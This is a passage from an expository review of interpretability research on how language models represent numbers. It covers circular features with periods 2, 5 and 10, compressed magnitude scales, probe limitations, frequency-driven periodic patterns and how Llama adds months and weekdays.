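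Pretrained models show a similar difference between the two operations. In Llama 3 1B, Štefánik and colleagues could read the result from the final hidden state with nearly 100 percent accuracy for addition but only about 80 percent for multiplication, where the waves were also visibly less regular. The proof may explain this difference, but the model is also worse at multiplication, and wrong or uncertain answers would by themselves make the waves less regular.

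## Evidence that models also encode approximate magnitude

To decide whether 812 or 375 is larger, a model needs only a rough idea of their sizes. Circular features with periods up to 100 can't provide this, because each repeats after at most 100 numbers. Zhu and colleagues had used linear probes to show that hidden states contain information about size. But a probe trained to predict a number's logarithm can stretch or compress the model's spacing to fit that target, so it doesn't show how the model itself spaces numbers. Later researchers measured the spacing more directly.

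### A compressed number line

People tend to judge numbers by their ratio, so 10 and 20 seem further apart than 110 and 120. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same compression of larger numbers in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and bands of 40 numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. The models had to repeat the last number in prompts such as "7=7, 1003=1003, 95=95, 12=", and the researchers kept the hidden state at the final equals sign when the model answered correctly. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each state to a position along a single direction.

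To measure the spacing, they averaged the positions within each band and fitted the gap between one band and the next with

gap(i) = α × β^i

The numbers grow tenfold from band to band. β is 10 on a linear scale, where the gaps also grow tenfold, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all gaps are equal. A β below 1 means even stronger compression. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with strings of random letters as long as the numbers.

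| Model | Order kept, numbers | β, numbers | Order kept, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |

The order columns give the rank correlation between position and size. For the letter strings, size is replaced by an arbitrary value that depends mostly on their length. Every β is far below 10, so the spacing is compressed in all six models, although β for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers were barely in order.

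Length could explain part of this result. Pythia and Mistral ordered the letter strings almost as well as the numbers, although the strings have no numerical value. Length alone can look like a logarithmic scale, as in the early layers that Zhu and colleagues probed. The average length rises by about one digit from each band to the next, so a direction that tracked only the number of digits would have equal gaps and a β of 1. The evidence for a number line is stronger in LLaMA-2 and GPT-2, which ordered the letter strings much less well.

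The value of β also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares, which looks for directions that track the plain value of the numbers, β for Mistral rose from 1.05 to 14.87. They prefer principal component analysis because it doesn't use the values and so cannot bias the spacing towards them. They did not edit any hidden states, so their results concern how models arrange numbers, not whether the models use that arrangement.

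### Distances between pairs of numbers

A distance analysis measures how far apart the hidden states are for each pair of numbers, which doesn't require choosing a direction. It then compares these distances with the ones each hypothesis predicts.

| Pair | Linear prediction | Logarithmic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 2 |

If the hidden states for 1 and 10 are about as far apart as those for 10 and 100, the spacing is closer to logarithmic than to linear.

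Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, applied this method to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the quantity, so 100 and 120 are as hard to tell apart as 10 and 12. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity", averaged the hidden states for each number, and computed the distances for all 325 pairs. Each number occurs in 25 pairs, so the distances are not independent. Cacioli therefore shuffled the numbers 10,000 times and checked how often a random order matched the predictions as well as the real one.

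In every layer in the upper half of both models, the logarithmic prediction fitted the distances better than the linear one. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear prediction. Qwen 2.5 7B had the same pattern with a weaker fit.

Cacioli also checked whether the number of digits could explain the result. With both predictors in the analysis, log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance and the number of digits 8 to 15 percent, so the number of digits is not the main cause here. But this comparison doesn't rule out the digit circles of Levy and Geva, because the number of digits is a poor proxy for them. The circles separate 300 from 700, although both have three digits.

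The compression may come from the training text. In a sample of web pages containing six million whole numbers up to 1,000, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones, which leads to approximately logarithmic spacing for frequencies like these. Cacioli notes that the evidence is only correlational, since nobody trained a model on text with different frequencies.

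### Why a good fit leaves room for circles

Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the magnitude predictions explained less than 20 percent of the variance in most layers. They always explained much more, so he never ran the test. Cacioli takes the good fit to mean that no sign of a periodic code was left to explain, but a periodic code can account for little of the variance and still matter.

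An analysis of the distances between hidden states could detect almost nothing but a line, even if a model needed a circle for exact arithmetic. Suppose that for the numbers 0 to 999, a line accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the hidden states and a circle of period 10 accounts for the remaining 1 percent. Neighbouring numbers are still about 18 times as far apart on the circle as on the line. If noise shifts the reading on the line by 3 numbers on average, the circle gives the correct last digit more than 99 percent of the time, while the line alone gives the exact number about 13 percent of the time.

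The 26 numbers would also have made a planned test for short periods weak. Sixteen of them end in 0, so they share one point on each of the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. The others are 1 to 9 and 15, and only 5 and 15 share a last digit, which leaves almost no opportunity to see a pattern repeat. And since 15 is the only number above 9 that doesn't end in 0, splitting the numbers by whether they end in 0 is nearly the same as splitting them into large and small.

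### Size mixed with spelling

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, studied similarity through the models' answers. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1, for every pair from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The numerical distance is based on logarithms and simplifies to

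1 − smaller number / larger number

The edit distance counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. 791 is closer to 785 in size than 685 is (a relative difference of 0.008, compared with 0.127), but 685 is closer in spelling because it differs from 785 by one digit instead of two.

Averaged over the models, numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21 percent, and the two together 73 percent. The shares changed with the wording of the prompt. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as str(785), the programming notation for text, numerical distance explained 41 percent and edit distance 31 percent. With int(785), the notation for whole numbers, the shares were 65 and 16 percent, so spelling still had an influence even when the prompt explicitly labeled the numbers as integers.

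This influence can lead to wrong decisions. The researchers asked the models to choose between test tubes of a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube whose number had similar digits to the target, rather than the one closer in value, 37 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11 percent and GPT-4o 0.02 percent. With five-digit numbers, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 47 percent.

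The apparent effect of spelling may partly come from a periodic code. Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't separate 785 from 685, so a model that judged similarity by them would also pick 685. However, edit distance still predicted the ratings when three of the models were given the numbers in base 4 or base 8, where decimal circles would be less useful. Marjieh and colleagues did not edit hidden states to separate the two explanations. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes could read both edit distance and numerical distance from the hidden state just before the rating, but the numerical probe's predictions also correlated somewhat with spelling (0.39).

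### The same numbers in different tasks

If context changes how a model judges numbers, it may also change where the model represents them. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen trained further on mathematics represent the numbers 1 to 9. They wrote sentences for tasks such as counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing, adding and naming odd numbers, then recorded each number's hidden state three quarters of the way through each model.

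The arrangement of the numbers relative to each other hardly changed between tasks. When the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the arrangement from one task to match another, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 after they shuffled the numbers. But in the mathematical Qwen model, the arrangements mostly lay along different directions of the hidden state. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 percent of the variance in another. A probe for size that works in one kind of sentence may therefore fail in another, even if the model orders the numbers equally well in both.

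Hu and colleagues also found a direction for size and one for odd and even numbers in the same hidden states, at an angle of 88.8°. Odd and even numbers alternate with period 2, so the same hidden states can encode both magnitude and a periodic feature. The angle is unsurprising, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, and the odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5. The angle between the directions for size and for prime numbers was only 68.8°. The primes in this range average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, so whether a number is prime is correlated with its size. The study involved no interventions, and nine numbers are too few to test for a period of 10.

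### What probes read and what models answer

Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that mix two notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. All seven compared numbers without error when both were in the same notation. For Mistral 7B, the linear probe with an R² above 0.998 had a median error of 2.3 percent, or about 13 for the number 570. On numbers in scientific papers from arXiv, R² was only 0.51 and the median error was 19 percent.

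The high score thus depended on the narrow format of the synthetic questions. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the hidden state. This would agree with Hu and colleagues' results.

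For numbers within about 15 percent of each other, comparing the probes' two size estimates identified the larger number no better than guessing. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained another linear probe to predict which number was larger from the models' activations at the end of the question. This probe was much more accurate than the models' own answers.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | With probe loss |
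|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions, whereas the models saw one worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, the position of the correct answer in that example. Swapping the two numbers in the example made Llama 2 always choose the first. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions, the models answered 91.6 percent correctly on average, so most of the gap came from a lack of training on the task rather than from an inability to express what they had computed.

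In the last column, Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models to make the comparison easier for the probe to read:

total loss = loss on the answer + 0.02 × loss of the comparison probe

This raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, though Llama 3.1 8B became slightly worse. The researchers conclude that better internal representations of magnitude improve the answers. But the probe loss rewards information about which number is larger, which is the answer itself. Adding a loss for the size of each number instead did not help. The researchers acknowledge that they never changed a representation while a model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show how the models use magnitude.

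### Which tasks depend on magnitude

None of these five studies tests whether magnitude contributes to exact addition. The evidence on this question comes from two other findings. Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment moved answers up or down but did not produce a chosen value. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the path for approximate size needs a separate path for the last digit to give the exact sum.

Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities written as expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama answered 75 percent of the questions correctly when the quantities differed by 5 percent, and 89 percent when one was three times the other. Cacioli then shifted the hidden states along a direction for log-magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the probabilities of Llama's answers about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic fit was best, the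 ratio was only 1.2. The change at layer 5 was still small, at 2.8 percentage points, and the direction is uncertain because Cacioli fitted its 4,096 weights to 26 numbers.

Logarithmic spacing also did not guarantee that a model could compare quantities. Both main models spaced durations and distances logarithmically but did no better than chance when comparing them. But the questions mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting minutes to hours rather than at comparing.

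Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, present much stronger evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Its hidden states arrange numbers on a curve, but patching a single direction at the first number was enough to change which number it chose. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the hidden state then contains

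v₁ f₁(a) + v₂ f₂(b)

Here v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ change with the sizes of the two numbers a and b. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a signal of which number is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues kept 12 of these neurons at their original values, patching the two directions had much less effect.

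The model's answers also show that this code can determine which number the model chooses but does not supply the digits it writes. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. The copied activations changed which position the model treated as larger, and the model then took the digits at that position from the prompt.

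The main tests used two-digit numbers with different first digits, so the tens digit always determined which was larger. The model might need something more precise to compare 47 with 43. Hindupur and colleagues also show only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still be able to compare numbers without them.

Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models seem to compare quantities with units by weighing the relative size of the numbers against that of the units, instead of first converting both quantities to the same unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tests them on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent of the variance in the preferences of Qwen3 4B. The lengths converted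 to a common scale explained less than 4 percent. Interventions on the differences between the numbers and between the units also steered the answers more reliably than interventions on the converted lengths.

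## Periodic patterns that come from number frequencies

The peaks found in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama also appear in other systems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They found the same peaks without using a model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of web pages.

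### How round numbers produce the peaks

People use round numbers far more often than the numbers next to them. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers in a 100-million-word collection of British English. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, 99 occurred 881 times and 101 occurred 429 times. Speakers often don't know the exact number or don't think it matters, so they use a round one, such as 100 for 103. Customs such as packs of ten and fiftieth anniversaries also make round numbers more common. According to *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, powers of ten appear on far more web pages than ordinary numbers do, and their lead grows with the size of the number.

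Woodin and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of roundness affects the frequency of numbers up to a million. After controlling for size and other kinds of roundness, they found that multiples of 10 are about 12 times as frequent as other numbers. Multiples of 5 are only about 6 percent more frequent, although some of them, such as 25 and 75, are common for other reasons.

A simple calculation shows how this leads to peaks. Suppose all numbers occur equally often, except that each number ending in 0 has a extra occurrences and each number ending in 5 has b. At numbers ending in 0, the cosines of periods 2, 5 and 10 are all 1. At numbers ending in 5, the cosine of period 5 is 1 and the other two are −1. The strengths of the three waves in the counts are therefore

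period 2: (a − b)/10

period 5: (a + b)/10

period 10: (a − b)/10

A preference for multiples of 10 alone would produce all three peaks. If people used numbers ending in 5 as often as numbers ending in 0, only the peak at 5 would remain. The calculation also predicts a peak at 3⅓ as strong as the one at 10, but Zhou and colleagues did not list one for the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, so a preference for numbers ending in 0 or 5 is probably not the whole explanation.

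To test whether frequencies are enough, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a training text with a random draw from all the numbers in the collection. Common numbers stayed common, but numbers no longer had any connection with the text around them. A transformer trained on this text still had almost the same peaks. It used the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so it probably needed different embeddings for common and rare numbers just to predict how often they occur.

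### Similar peaks, different probe scores

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a probe can recover the remainder from embeddings that have these peaks. They trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. The networks included a transformer, an LSTM (an older design that processes one token at a time and updates a memory at each step), and Gated DeltaNet (a newer design that also keeps a running memory).

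The probe computes one weighted sum of the embedding for each possible remainder and picks the largest. Guessing is right half the time for mod 2 but only a tenth of the time for mod 10, so the researchers reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means accuracy at chance level, and a κ of 100 percent means no errors. For mod 10, a κ of 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5 percent.

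| Source of the embeddings | κ, mod 2 | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw counts | chance | chance |

All four have clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The raw counts could hardly have scored better, because they give the probe only one value per number, and the counts of numbers with the same last digit are spread over the whole scale. For example, 10 is much more common than 990. The LSTM's failure is more surprising, because its embeddings have 1,024 values and more power at period 10 (the squared strength of the wave, added up over all these values) than the transformer's.

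### A theorem with eight numbers

Fu and colleagues proved that a peak can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe does barely better than chance. Their construction works for any period, and eight numbers are enough to show the idea. Each number n from 0 to 7 can be written as

n = 2m + r

where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m says which pair the number belongs to. Now compare two embeddings that consist of a single value.

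| n | r | m | 10r + m | 10r + 100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 110 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 210 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 310 |

The wave of period 2 is 1 at even numbers and −1 at odd ones. Its strength in the first embedding is

(0 − 10 + 1 − 11 + 2 − 12 + 3 − 13)/8 = −5

and in the second

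(0 − 10 + 100 − 110 + 200 − 210 + 300 − 310)/8 = −5

The two numbers in a pair have the same m, so its contribution cancels out whether it is multiplied by 1 or by 100. The power at period 2 is therefore identical.

When each number is embedded as a single value, a linear probe for odd and even is a threshold on that value. In the first embedding, the even numbers have values between 0 and 3 and the odd ones between 10 and 13, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. In the second, even and odd numbers alternate along the line. A threshold of 5 classifies 0 and the four odd numbers correctly but misclassifies 2, 4 and 6. No threshold gets more than five of the eight right.

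With more numbers the second embedding gets worse. For N numbers and T remainders, a linear probe can cut the line into at most T intervals and must give each interval one label. Within an interval, every complete run of T numbers contains each remainder once, so the label is right for one of them. Only the incomplete runs at the T − 1 cuts can add a correct answer each, which gives

accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)/N

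For eight numbers and T = 2, this is 5/8. For the last digits of 0 to 999, it is 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

According to the other part of the theorem, no linear probe can beat chance without any power at period T or its fractions (T/2, T/3 and so on). This holds for the logistic regression probes that Fu and colleagues trained, which learn nothing if every remainder has the same average embedding, but other linear probes can still beat chance. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings 0, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 1, the even and odd averages are both 1, so there is no power at period 2, yet a threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies five of the six numbers as even or odd.

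A real embedding has many values, so a probe can search for a direction in which the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Even in the best direction, the ratio of separation to spread was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The Fourier spectrum cannot show this difference because it adds up the power over all the values, regardless of which directions the spread occupies. Fu and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how common they are. If so, they resemble the second embedding in the table, with the steep fall in frequency from small numbers to large ones in place of 100m.

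### What makes remainders readable

To find out where the transformer's readable remainders came from, Fu and colleagues changed one aspect of the training text at a time.

| Training text | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
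| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change. The swapped text kept the words but took its numbers, in their original order, from a different document. This preserved the sequence of numbers but broke their connection with the words. The fall in κ from 85.4 to 28.8 percent shows that the words around a number matter a great deal, but they are not the only source. When the model had access to only one number at a time, with its normal surroundings, κ reached 45.0 percent, and it rose as more numbers became visible together.

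These experiments don't show which words help. "Nearly" and "over" might, since they often precede round numbers, but they would only help distinguish a round number like 380 from 377, not 377 from 373.

Linear probes can miss a remainder that the embeddings contain. On the unchanged text, κ was 96.1 percent for mod 2 and 85.4 percent for mod 10, but only 63.5 percent for mod 5. The mod 10 probe was right 87 percent of the time and the mod 5 probe only 71 percent. The last digit determines the remainder mod 5, so the information was there. But a linear probe uses weighted sums, which cannot easily group 2 with 7 if the embeddings place them far apart, as a ten-step circle does. Neither a peak nor a low probe score is therefore enough to tell whether a model has a remainder.

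The network's design also made a difference, as did the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights during training. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon.

| Network | κ, mod 10, with Muon | κ, mod 10, with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | chance |

The first comparison used Muon to train the transformer and AdamW to train the LSTM. When both are trained with AdamW, the gap is still 72 points. An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's κ to 85 percent for mod 2 and 39 percent for mod 10. With these connections, each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. Fu and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it further.

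The problem seems to be limited to unusual networks, since large pretrained models have readable remainders for all three periods.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8% | −10.4% | 98.4% | −12.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | −10.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

A negative κ means the probe did worse than guessing. Round numbers can't explain why the remainder mod 3 is readable in Llama 3 8B, or mod 7 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Larger and newer models must learn from something else in their training data, perhaps calculations.

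Fu and colleagues also looked for a practical benefit by training two of their transformers further on six- and nine-digit addition. The one first trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. But the random numbers had also kept the second model from learning anything else about numbers from the text, such as which of two is larger, so readable remainders may not explain the difference.

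### How neighbouring words give embeddings a shape

Why would the company a word keeps place it on a circle? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out an answer for simple word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is

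M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)))

where P(i) is how often the word i occurs and P(i, j) is how often the two occur together. M is zero if they meet only by chance and positive if they meet more often than that. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of all these values. These patterns are its eigenvectors, lists that keep their shape, apart from a scale factor λ, when one multiplies them by the table.

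For months, M depends mainly on how far apart two months are, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. Call this value C(d) for a gap of d months. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave then gives

Σ C(d) cos(k(i + d)) = [Σ C(d) cos(kd)] × cos(ki)

with the sums running over all gaps around the year. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. The wave keeps its shape, and the bracket is its λ. The same holds for the sine, with the same λ, so the embeddings contain cosine and sine in pairs, which form circles. The radius of each circle is proportional to √λ. Since neighbouring months occur together most often, the slowest wave, with one turn per year, has the largest circle.

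In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average value for each gap predicted those of individual month pairs with an R² of 0.87. On the resulting circle, successive months were typically 31° apart, close to the ideal 30°. They also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including those of musical chords and positions in the sky.

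A sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as the years of history, has similar waves, but they don't fit into the sequence a whole number of times. Karkada and colleagues predicted that such a sequence would form an open curve with ripples instead of a closed circle, and they found one in both word embeddings and a large language model. They put number lines in the same category as years but did not test number lines.

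The theory explains how embeddings encode a number's size more easily than how they encode its remainders. If two numbers occurred together less often the further apart they were, the slow waves would dominate and the embeddings would form a curve ordered by size, with no special role for period 10. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 require another regularity, such as numbers with the same last digit appearing in similar surroundings. The swapping experiment is evidence that ordinary text has some such regularity, since the remainders became much harder to read once the surroundings no longer matched.

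Words can end up on the same circle without occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the values for pairs of months from the table and still obtained a circle with the months in the right order. The order can be recovered from other words, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough, but the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The same effect may explain why Fu and colleagues could read remainders from a transformer that never saw two numbers together.

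The proofs apply to embeddings that give each word a single fixed position, but a language model's hidden states also depend on context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the hidden states for the months get closer to a circle from one layer to the next. The theory doesn't cover this change.

### Learning periods from addition alone

Remainders can also become readable in models without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on only addition. In one version, the tokenizer split numbers of up to nine digits into groups of three digits. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

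With nine digits, the embeddings developed sharp peaks, and the probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect with either optimizer. With three digits, the results depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights. Muon produced peaks at unrelated periods, and all the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one network learned to solve new problems after a delay, and the other never did.

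Splitting numbers into tokens forces the network to calculate remainders. To add 700 and 600 in the last group of three digits, it has to write 300 and carry 1. In general, each group of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit addition modulo 1,000 because they divide 1,000, so a sum's position on a circle with one of these periods stays the same when the sum wraps around. If all sums stay below 1,000, the problems have the same answers modulo 1,111.

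Longer numbers are also harder to add and far more varied, so in a further test Fu and colleagues had both networks add six-digit numbers. The network with tokens of up to three digits developed the peaks and the readable remainders, while the network with single tokens for most six-digit numbers developed neither. This rules out the length of the numbers as the cause, though the second network also had a far larger vocabulary and so fewer examples for each embedding. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* separates the effects of input and output tokens in small models that add three-digit numbers. Most of tokenization's effect on performance came from the output tokens, which fits an explanation based on the form of the answer.

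The periods also depend on the base. When Fu and colleagues had networks add six-digit numbers in base 15, probes could read the remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 instead of mod 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A decimal digit is determined by its remainders mod 2 and mod 5. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5. A network can therefore add the last digits by adding mod 2 and mod 5 separately. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 can't be split like this because its only prime factor is 2. This accounts for the difference between the bases but can't fully explain the failure in base 16, because the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned circles for addition mod 113, which is prime and doesn't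 split either.

These results narrow a 2024 conclusion by Zhou and three colleagues, all of whom also worked on the new study. They had trained GPT-2 XL on addition from random weights, found no short waves, and concluded that pretraining on text was crucial for producing them. Every number and every sum in that experiment was a single token. The new networks had no reliable periodic features under that condition either. But training on addition alone can produce the features if the numbers span several tokens, so the 2024 conclusion applies to single-token addition, not to all models trained from scratch.

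## How Llama adds numbers, months and weekdays

Months repeat every twelve steps and weekdays every seven, so neither fits the periods of 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in order around one circle and the weekdays around another. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders for each model by direction, inspected the groups by eye, and found one group for the months and another for the weekdays. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

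Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Mistral got 125 of 144 month questions right and Llama 143. To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers trained a circular probe at the month or weekday token. They then moved the hidden state to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

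A natural guess was that the models add months by rotating around this circle. Each month takes up 30°, so August, the eighth month, is at 240°. Adding six months means adding 180°, which gives 420°. That is the same as 60°, the position of February. This would be the Clock algorithm with a period of 12. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer to weekday questions in Mistral's later layers. They found it after subtracting everything that could be explained by separate codes for the starting day and the number of days. They suggested that the models might use the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but did not trace the calculation.

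Feucht and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B adds months. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, and then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes were a first hint that it does not add months on a circle. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about intervals of up to 24 months. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 percent when it had to continue past December. If it were adding on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Longer intervals explain part of the drop, but the published figures imply that even for intervals of up to 12 months, accuracy past December was only about 67 percent. This hint is weak, because Llama 3 8B had almost no trouble passing December in the earlier study, which worded the questions differently and compared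 only the scores of valid answers.

### Distributed alignment search

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Researchers first write down a causal model, a short procedure with named quantities. For the month questions, these are the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The method then searches for the part of the hidden state that plays the role of one of these quantities.

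A search is necessary because a quantity rarely has a single value in the hidden state to itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden values are

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose a researcher tries to change x₁ to 1 by copying h₁ from a run with the inputs 1 and 1, where it is 0.60. The total becomes 1.54 and the network still answers no, although both inputs should now count as 1. Copying the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead changes x₁ alone. The total is then 1.88, and the network answers yes.

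In a language model, nobody knows these directions in advance, so the method learns them by gradient descent. If h is the hidden state for one prompt and h′ the hidden state for another, the edit is

new h = h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Training changes only R, not the language model, until the model's answers match those of the causal model. For example, the first prompt might ask for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If R has captured the starting month, the edited model should answer December, which is two months after October.

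Feucht and colleagues trained each R on 3,584 pairs of prompts, using up to 16 directions, and tested it on 512 other pairs. They did this separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. The table shows how often the edit at the last token of the prompt in layer 18 produced the predicted answer. The first two columns are from just before that layer's MLP, and the third is from just after it.

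| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

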